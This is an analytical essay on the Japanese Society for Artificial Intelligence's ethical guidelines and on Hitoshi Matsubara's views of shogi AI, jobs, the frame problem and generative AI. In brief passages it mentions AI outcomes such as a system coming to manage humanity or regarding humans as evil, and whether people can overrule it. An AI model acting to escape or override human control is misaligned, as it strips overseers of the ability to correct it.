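| 4. Fairness | Recognise that AI may create new inequality and discrimination; develop it without bias, as something everyone can use |
| 5. Security | Keep AI safe and under control; give users enough information |
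| 6. Integrity | Make no false or unclear claims; explain a system's limits truthfully |
| 7. Accountability | Check how one's own AI performs and what effects it has; warn society of dangers; try to prevent misuse |
| 8. Communication | Help the public understand AI; learn from the public's views; keep improving oneself |
| 9. Compliance by AI | AI must follow the same rules if it is to become a member of society |

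The English text of the guidelines is stricter than the Japanese original, which is presumably the version most JSAI members read. In the English, members "shall undertake and comply with these guidelines", while in the Japanese they try to act with the guidelines in mind. Under Article 1, the English wording is that members "need to eliminate" threats to human safety, while the Japanese is that they make an effort to eliminate them.

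Article 7 is the most demanding. A member who finds a potential danger must effectively warn the whole of society, and people who report misuse must not suffer for it, but the article makes no one responsible for protecting them. It can also conflict with Article 2. An engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement might find a dangerous fault in her employer's system. She would have to respect the agreement under Article 2 and warn the public under Article 7, and the guidelines don't rank these duties.

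*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* points out that the final text also contains nothing about sexism or gender. Article 4 deals with discrimination that may come from using AI, whereas the cover's critics had complained about the people who make AI. The paper concludes that JSAI treated the affair as a failure to communicate with the public. Matsuo's statement gives this reading some support. He described the guidelines as "expressing what is obvious", and approvingly quoted a panellist, Shun Tutiya, who wanted the public to know that AI researchers were not mad scientists. By 2016, however, the committee had other worries that had little to do with the cover, so it may have left gender out because its attention had moved on. JSAI has dealt with the original complaint more directly elsewhere. Its anti-harassment policy for conferences and meetings lists gender first among the grounds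 covered, and in 2021 JSAI reported on a symposium about diversity and inclusion among AI researchers.

### Article 9

Under Article 9, AI must follow the other articles just as JSAI's members do to count as "a member or a quasi-member of society", meaning society at large rather than JSAI. The guidelines do not define a quasi-member or specify who decides when a system has become one.

Matsuo gave several reasons for including the article. He wanted the guidelines to be reflexive, meaning they also apply to whatever researchers build by following them, and he compared this to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. He thought people who had grown up with *Astro Boy* and the robot cat Doraemon could easily imagine AI as part of society. He also pointed to the debate in the European Union over legal personhood for robots. Above all, he wanted to provoke questions, such as what it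 means to be a member of society and what it would mean for AI to comply. At an open discussion in May 2017, he added that the article was for high-level AI that did not yet exist, according to JSAI's *【Report】Open Discussion* (2017).

Compliance is easier to judge in a specific case. Imagine an AI system that runs shared taxis in a small town, rather like the service Matsubara's company offers. Each day it receives 900 requests from the town centre and 100 from a hillside district, and it can choose between two plans:

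| | Average wait, centre | Average wait, hillside | Average wait, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 8 minutes | 28 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Plan B | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 10.5 minutes |

A system designed only to cut the overall average wait will choose Plan A, and people on the hillside will wait more than three times as long as everyone else. Under Article 4 it should probably choose Plan B. But the article sets no maximum gap, so somebody has to choose one. If the operator sets it at 10 minutes, Plan A's 20-minute gap is too large, while Plan B's 5-minute gap is acceptable.

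An engineer can also test whether a system follows some of the other articles. The system should refuse to sell records of passengers' hospital trips to an advertiser (Article 3), stop when the operator tells it to (Article 5) and give honest arrival times (Article 6). Article 8 is much harder to test, because it is unclear what learning earnestly from the public's views or striving for self-improvement would mean for a taxi dispatch system, beyond updating its software.

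*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* objects that Article 9 blurs the distinction between humans and AI as ethical subjects and treats it as one that will disappear in the future. If the AI itself has a duty to be fair, the company that runs the taxis could blame it for the waits on the hillside. The paper also argues that such visions of the future draw attention away from present harms, including discrimination within the AI field.

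Matsuo's stated aim of starting a discussion doesn't fully answer the first objection, because a rule can confuse people about responsibility even if it is meant to make them think. A better answer is that Article 9 doesn't reduce members' duties. Article 5 still requires them to keep AI under control, and Article 7 requires them to check its effects. In the taxi example, a person chose the goal and either set a limit on the gap or forgot to, so a developer who belongs to JSAI would remain answerable for the result. The objection would be stronger against a system that set its own goals, and the guidelines contain no rule for dividing responsibility between such a system and its makers.

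The second objection has some merit, since the committee had said only months earlier that risks from people were more pressing, but eight of the nine articles concern people.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications drew on JSAI's committee, and on several of the same experts, when it prepared its own guidelines for AI developers and users. Like JSAI's text, these cover themes such as privacy and accountability, but they omit JSAI's requirement that AI itself comply with the guidelines.

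### Enforcement and later additions

The guidelines have no means of enforcement. Matsuo said there was no immediate plan to check whether papers or research projects conformed to them, though the committee would reconsider if most members and the public wanted this. The society can expel members, and expulsions were on the agenda of its 2014 general meeting, but the guidelines attach no penalty to a breach. They also contain no tests or thresholds, and they place no duties on companies or on engineers who don't belong to JSAI.

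*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* describes these gaps as part of a national pattern of "ethics-washing", in which organisations adopt fine principles and change little. The claim that little changed is hard to refute, because JSAI has no procedure that would show whether anyone behaved differently. The charge is less convincing if it means that the committee acted in bad faith. Matsuo's slides show that he wanted the AI community to speak before outsiders did, but he also said openly that nobody would be checking.

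The Asilomar AI Principles, which the US-based Future of Life Institute released in January 2017, are broader than JSAI's guidelines. The 23 principles were distilled from dozens of earlier documents. At the May 2017 discussion, Ema compared the two texts by dividing the subject into the conduct of researchers, the governance and social effects of AI, and AI that itself behaves ethically. She placed JSAI's guidelines mostly in the first category, with Article 9 in the third. The Asilomar principles were mainly about governance and social effects. They were meant for funders and lawyers as well as engineers, and they also addressed the prospect of general AI. JSAI's guidelines cover the conduct of researchers and the behaviour of future AI, but contain little about institutions.

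The Asilomar principles also deal with an arms race in autonomous weapons. JSAI's guidelines don't mention weapons, although Article 1 commits members to peace. In its joint article, the committee had suggested that Japan might become known for using AI peacefully.

JSAI does not appear to have revised the guidelines since 2017, but it has added related activities and statements. The committee got a new chair in 2018, and in 2019 JSAI created an award for work on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI. JSAI issued a message on large generative models in April 2023 and a set of recommendations for its fortieth anniversary on 13 June 2026.

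## His views on the singularity, work and generative AI

Matsubara expects machines to overtake people but has not said when. In slides from February 2017, he cited Ray Kurzweil's date of about 2045 for the singularity, the supposed point at which AI exceeds human intelligence and then drives its own progress. He commented that the date and the meaning of "ability" were unclear, but things were certainly moving in that direction. On another slide, he wondered whether the singularity had already come in shogi. This was only half true, since programs had passed the best players but people still wrote the programs and ran the training.

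In the 2016 interview he had applied the idea to government. He said AI could learn from data on human actions and eventually make better decisions on social issues than people do. Whether people could leave economic policy to it "would be another question", he said. He did not return to that question in his lectures of 2017, 2018 and 2025.

In a lecture printed in August 2018, Matsubara said AI would gradually overtake people in one field after another, but did not see this as a threat. He pictured the future as "a person with a smartphone", who can already do things that nobody could do alone, such as finding the quickest train connection in seconds. By April 2025, when he lectured to staff at Japan's Ministry of Finance, he thought the idea of a human being would come to include the device. He mentioned neither the singularity nor 2045.

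He has said little about losing control of AI. The 2017 slides list three pessimistic outcomes: AI comes to regard human existence as an evil, bad people use it to dominate others, or it manages humanity. He gave no probabilities and did not explain how any of these might happen. In his optimistic future, computers handle production and pay for a basic income, people live as they please, and AI watches over them. The same system could be described as "watching over" people or "managing" them. The difference is whether people can overrule it, which is close to the question he had left open in 2016. The smartphone comparison doesn't help here, because a phone mostly does nothing until its owner uses it.

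Matsubara is more definite about regulation. In 2025 he called bans on generative AI pointless, because once people see that a technology works, they find out how to build it. His examples were the Model T Ford, which other companies soon imitated, and the Japanese craftsmen who copied imported guns. Cars at first had no speed limits, and drivers needed no licence. Society added these rules later and has kept using cars although they still kill people. He therefore accepts rules, but he did not say which ones AI needs. Easy copying also makes a ban harder to enforce, not pointless, as his own gun example shows. Japan now controls guns very tightly, although it is no secret how to make one.

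### From shogi to society

Matsubara's confidence that people can live with AI comes largely from shogi. He thinks other fields will go through what shogi went through, and in May 2015 he listed lessons for them.

In Matsubara's view, people hate to lose. When professional shogi players began losing to programs, angry comments flooded their blogs, including some from people who didn't follow the game. Others decided that shogi had little to do with intelligence after all. In 2017 he said that nobody minds a car beating a sprinter because people have always lost to animals and machines in physical contests, but they had never lost at thinking. In 2025 he said the friction had lasted from the late 2000s to the mid-2010s and ended once the programs were clearly ahead. He sees the online arguments over generative AI as a similar transition.

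Shogi professionals kept their living when programs became stronger than they were, because fans want to watch people play each other. Many occupations lack this advantage. Someone who orders a translation, for example, usually just wants the translation. The shogi world also tried to keep AI out of its matches. In October 2016, three days before a title match, it suspended the challenger, Hiroyuki Miura, on suspicion of consulting a smartphone during games. Miura, who had lost to GPS Shogi in 2013, denied it. An independent panel found him innocent, though it thought the suspension had been unavoidable. According to Matsubara's slides, players could no longer use smartphones during games. Professionals get on well with AI partly because they keep it out of their matches.

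Matsubara also suggested that champions might avoid a decisive match until machines had quietly passed them, and that other fields might use the same tactic. In shogi, the reigning Meijin did play a machine in 2017 and lost, as Kimura recounts. Most professions would find a comparison harder to avoid, because anyone can give an AI the profession's exam papers. Matsubara reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek had reached the pass mark for every course in that year's University of Tokyo entrance exam. A profession can still object, sometimes rightly, that exams are not real work.

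His next lesson was that programs can keep improving after they surpass people, by learning from games against each other. These games can include many positions that are rare in human play, such as a king escaping into the enemy camp. But economic policy, like fiction, has no equivalent of winning, and nobody can replay a year of a country's history with a different tax rate. Shogi is therefore weak support for his suggestion that AI could surpass people at social decisions by learning from what people have done.

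Mathematics is a better match because a computer can check a proof. The University of Tokyo mathematician Hokuto Konno wrote *AIについての追記* ("A postscript on AI") for prospective graduate students in November (Konno 2026). He expects people to remember 2026 as the year when AI's effect on mathematics crossed a threshold. He considers the possibility that verified results will accumulate faster than anyone can understand them, and says that this accumulation alone would mean little to him.

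Matsubara had met the same problem in shogi. He once asked a professional to provide commentary at a tournament between programs, and the professional wondered whether there was any point, since humans could not explain the moves. Matsubara told the story in 2018 as a warning. He said that a shogi player may be content to win without knowing why, but nobody will take a medicine or buy a share without an explanation. He overstated this a little, since doctors prescribe some drugs that are poorly understood if trials show that they help. An AI's advice on a single patient is harder to trust on that basis, because there may be no trial of similar cases.

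His argument ends with cooperation between people and computers. In 2015 he promoted "advanced shogi", in which each side is a person and a computer playing as a pair. He expected a pair to be stronger than either partner alone. But the human helps only if they correct more moves than they spoil. Suppose a program finds the best move in 95 positions out of 100, and its partner corrects one of the five mistakes but replaces three good moves with worse ones. The pair then finds the best move in 93 positions, two fewer than the program alone. If the program improves to 99, the partner can correct at most one mistake, and spoiling one good move would cancel that gain.

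Matsubara has not dealt with this problem directly, but his examples changed. By 2018 he was describing the young champion Sota Fujii as an "AI native" who had learned from programs, and in 2025 he said that studying with AI had made professionals in general stronger than those of ten years earlier. He described a title game in which Fujii and Takuya Nagase followed known lines for 75 moves. Nagase then departed from those lines with a pawn move he had prepared, and soon attacked one of Fujii's silvers. Most people would have moved the silver to safety, but Fujii ignored the threat, attacked and won. Matsubara thought Fujii was strong because he dared to play moves that a program can choose but most people find frightening.

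This kind of cooperation can last even if the human adds nothing to the program's play, because its purpose is to help the human improve. That doesn't support the division of labour Matsubara predicted in 2018, in which people keep the problems that AI can't handle. An employer who only wants the work done has no reason to keep a human partner who makes the result worse.

### The frame problem

In 2018 Matsubara said that AI surpassed people in games first because games have clear rules and a limited range of things to consider, while most real problems have neither. He also said that AI had not yet solved the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter to an action without examining all of them.

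John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, AI researchers first saw it as the question of how to represent in logic what an action changes without also listing the huge number of things it does not change. Philosophers saw a wider puzzle in how people manage to consider only what is relevant.

The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too and explodes. A JSAI handout from 2018 describes two later robots. The designers build one to consider side effects, and it is still checking whether moving the bomb will bring down the ceiling or change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off.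 They build the next to consider only relevant facts, but it starts sorting every fact it can think of into relevant and irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

A shogi program doesn't have this problem, because the rules specify what each move changes. When a pawn advances one square, every other piece stays where it was unless the pawn captures it. The program doesn't need to account for anything outside the game, such as the colour of the walls.

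Matsubara and the AI researcher Koiti Hasida argued that people don't solve the frame problem either. Ueno (1997) takes the same view in a University of Tokyo thesis on autonomous systems, reasoning that people can't check everything because they can process far less information than their surroundings contain. Yet the problem rarely troubles them in daily life. For example, someone leaving for work doesn't wonder whether the floor will hold, and occasionally forgets their keys.

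Ryo Haji disagrees, arguing in *「フレーム問題」の解消* ("Dissolving the frame problem") that the frame problem does not exist for people. Haji says it belongs only to AI research as currently practised, which will not achieve AI until it overcomes the problem. The two sides partly differ over what a solution would be. People have one if that means usually noticing what matters, but plainly not if it means never overlooking a relevant fact. The disagreement matters in practice because, if people get by without a solution, a machine could too, as long as it doesn't overlook important things much more often than they do.

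This makes Matsubara's 2018 forecast less certain than it sounds. He said that real-world problems without clear rules would stay with people "at least for the time being", and that people would consult AI when they could narrow a problem down. In April 2025 he still thought human experts were ahead of AI on many such problems. The Remote Labor Index is a fairly direct test of this. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026).

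People therefore still did better on most of the projects, and Matsubara's forecast held for about eight years. But the gap has shrunk so fast that the forecast is no longer a safe basis for planning a career. The index may also overstate what the machines can do, because a client has already written a brief for each project. Deciding what needs doing is closer to the problem that Dennett's robots failed to solve.

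### Jobs, inequality and education

In a 2016 interview, Matsubara said that AI would take over routine work first and then work that involves decisions, and that it would largely replace the many jobs about as complicated as Go or shogi. Later in the interview he said there was no need to worry about losing job opportunities, which is hard to reconcile with these predictions.

His example was station clerks, who used to punch passengers' tickets by hand at the entrance and collect them at the exit. Automatic gates now do this, but stations still have clerks to do other work. He added that computers had created new jobs for programmers and systems engineers. He expected higher productivity to raise incomes for everyone, particularly in Japan, where the population would shrink.

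The statements are compatible if AI takes over tasks and people move on to new ones. But the example doesn't show that this will happen, because it leaves out the number of clerks. If a station had twelve clerks before the gates and has four now, the job has changed and eight positions have gone. His slides of February 2017 list station clerks among the Japanese jobs that AI could easily replace. The list came from the Nomura Research Institute, which had worked with Michael Osborne of Oxford University, and the jobs at risk made up 49 per cent of the workforce.

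His example of new jobs has also weakened. By 2025 he was telling the Finance Ministry that generative AI could do his students' programming homework perfectly. His 2017 slides had also listed copywriters and art directors as hard to replace, but in 2025 he said AI was beginning to manage work that depends on taste and feeling. Taxi drivers were on the list of jobs at risk, and he could point to driverless taxis in the United States and China. The main difficulty is that displaced workers need other jobs to move to, and Matsubara expects AI to catch up in field after field, while ticket gates could do only one thing.

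He did see a risk of inequality. He said in 2016 that a worker of 60 can't live on what he learned at 20, and that AI would make knowledge go out of date even faster. People who kept up could expect higher pay, and the gap between them and everyone else might widen. He wanted to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible but proposed no tax or welfare payment to do it. His 2017 slides include a basic income, but for a future in which people no longer need to work rather than one in which they all find new jobs.

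Matsubara thought AI could improve teaching by testing students often and choosing what each should learn next, whereas a professor has to teach to the average student. He thought university teachers would still have work of their own. He insisted that teachers in kindergartens and elementary schools must always be human, because their task is to develop children's personalities.

In a 2018 talk on education, Matsubara asked how much people still need to memorise, and whether writing Chinese characters or spelling English words correctly should count as an ability. Konno has since answered for mathematics, arguing that although machines have long been able to solve quadratic equations, a student who has never solved one by hand will struggle to understand what solving an equation means. Konno thinks this applies at every level, and advises students to test their understanding by explaining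 each line to someone else without notes. AI has helped Konno examine far more examples, which Konno cautiously compares to the way top Go and shogi players have deepened their understanding.

Habu holds a similar view. He thinks people who ask their own questions can learn in half a year what used to take five years. But he also recommends practising without AI, by facing unfamiliar positions or debating problems with other people and making mistakes together. Matsubara conceded in 2025 that people with smartphones might think less, but he was content as long as they could do more with the phone than they could before. That standard works for finding a restaurant but is a poor one for education, where the aim is to improve the person.

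### ChatGPT and later systems

Matsubara is a visiting professor at Ritsumeikan University, whose notice of public lectures, *公開講座のご案内* (2026), lists his 14 October 2026 lecture on what it means to make things in the age of AI. His fullest comments on generative AI are in the April 2025 lecture.

He admitted there that ChatGPT had surprised AI researchers. They all knew the transformer, the method behind it, but none of them believed it could produce such fluent language. He attributed its success to the huge amount of text it had learned from. The program repeatedly predicts the most likely next word, which he said also explains its mistakes. If most articles in that text name Shigeru Ishiba as prime minister but some older ones name Fumio Kishida, it will occasionally answer "Kishida". He said developers had reduced such errors but could not eliminate them.

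Matsubara advised users to ask several AI systems an important question and generally to trust the answer if they all agreed. This catches random errors but is less useful when the systems have learned from the same out-of-date articles, because they may all make the same mistake. He used AI to find the right English for delicate emails and checked the result.

He also said that generative AI doesn't understand the meaning of its sentences at all, and that researchers can say so for certain because they know the algorithm. This is the weakest argument in the lecture. A few minutes earlier he had said that deep learning networks are too complex for people to analyse, so nobody can tell how a Go program arrived at a good move. Researchers can know how a network learns without knowing what it has learned, so his reason doesn't establish his claim about meaning, though the claim may still be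 true.

Matsubara worked on a manga, published in 2020, in the style of Osamu Tezuka, the author of *Astro Boy*. He estimated AI's share of the result at about 10 per cent. He also worked on a new *Black Jack* story in 2023, which used generative AI, and estimated AI's share at about 30 per cent.

Matsubara changed his mind about what AI can do, but his view of its nature changed much less. In 2018 he said that his story-writing program and a haiku program understood nothing of what they wrote, and in 2025 he said the same of far better systems. He still thought of AI as a tool that makes its user more capable.

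### Nakashima's faster curve

Hideyuki Nakashima, who led the shogi project with Matsubara and now chairs Mirai Share with him, has argued that change will be much faster. In *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている* ("AI systems are evolving faster than exponentially"), Nakashima and Tsuda (2025) say that Kurzweil based his forecast for 2045 on chips getting faster and ignored the programs that run on them.

Nakashima and Tsuda start their argument with a chip that stays the same size while its parts become N times denser, so it can hold a program N times larger. If the parts mostly exchange signals with their neighbours, as they do in the graphics processors that run transformers, the shorter distances also make the chip faster by the square root of N. With N = 4, it holds a program four times larger and runs twice as fast, an eightfold gain if the two are multiplied. They add that a program N times larger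 can handle more than N times as much information, and conclude that progress is an exponential of an exponential. Such a sequence might go 4, 16, 256, 65,536, whereas ordinary doubling goes 2, 4, 8, 16.

The gains in size and speed are not enough to produce such a curve. If density doubles every two years, the product of size and speed doubles about every 16 months, which is faster but still an ordinary exponential. The conclusion therefore holds only if programs become exponentially more capable as they grow. The number of possible programs does grow exponentially with size, but most of them are useless.

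Matsubara agrees that hardware matters. He said in 2018 that many of AI's basic algorithms dated from the first boom of the 1950s and 1960s and had needed better computers to work. But he judges progress field by field, according to whether the rules are clear, and has not derived a growth rate from hardware improvements.

Before he stressed speed, Nakashima (2019) wrote in *複雑系情報処理としてのAI研究とその方法論* ("AI research as complex-systems information processing") that deep learning relies on past data and can't do everything. He praised people's ability to pick out relevant knowledge and reach a suitable answer, with occasional mistakes, and said AI researchers had tried and failed to reproduce it. The 2025 paper is about computing power and doesn't show that machines have acquired this ability. The rise on the Remote Labor Index suggests that they are getting better at work that requires it, and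 faster than one would expect from Matsubara's cautious language. But two scores a year apart are too few to show whether progress follows Nakashima's curve or an ordinary exponential.
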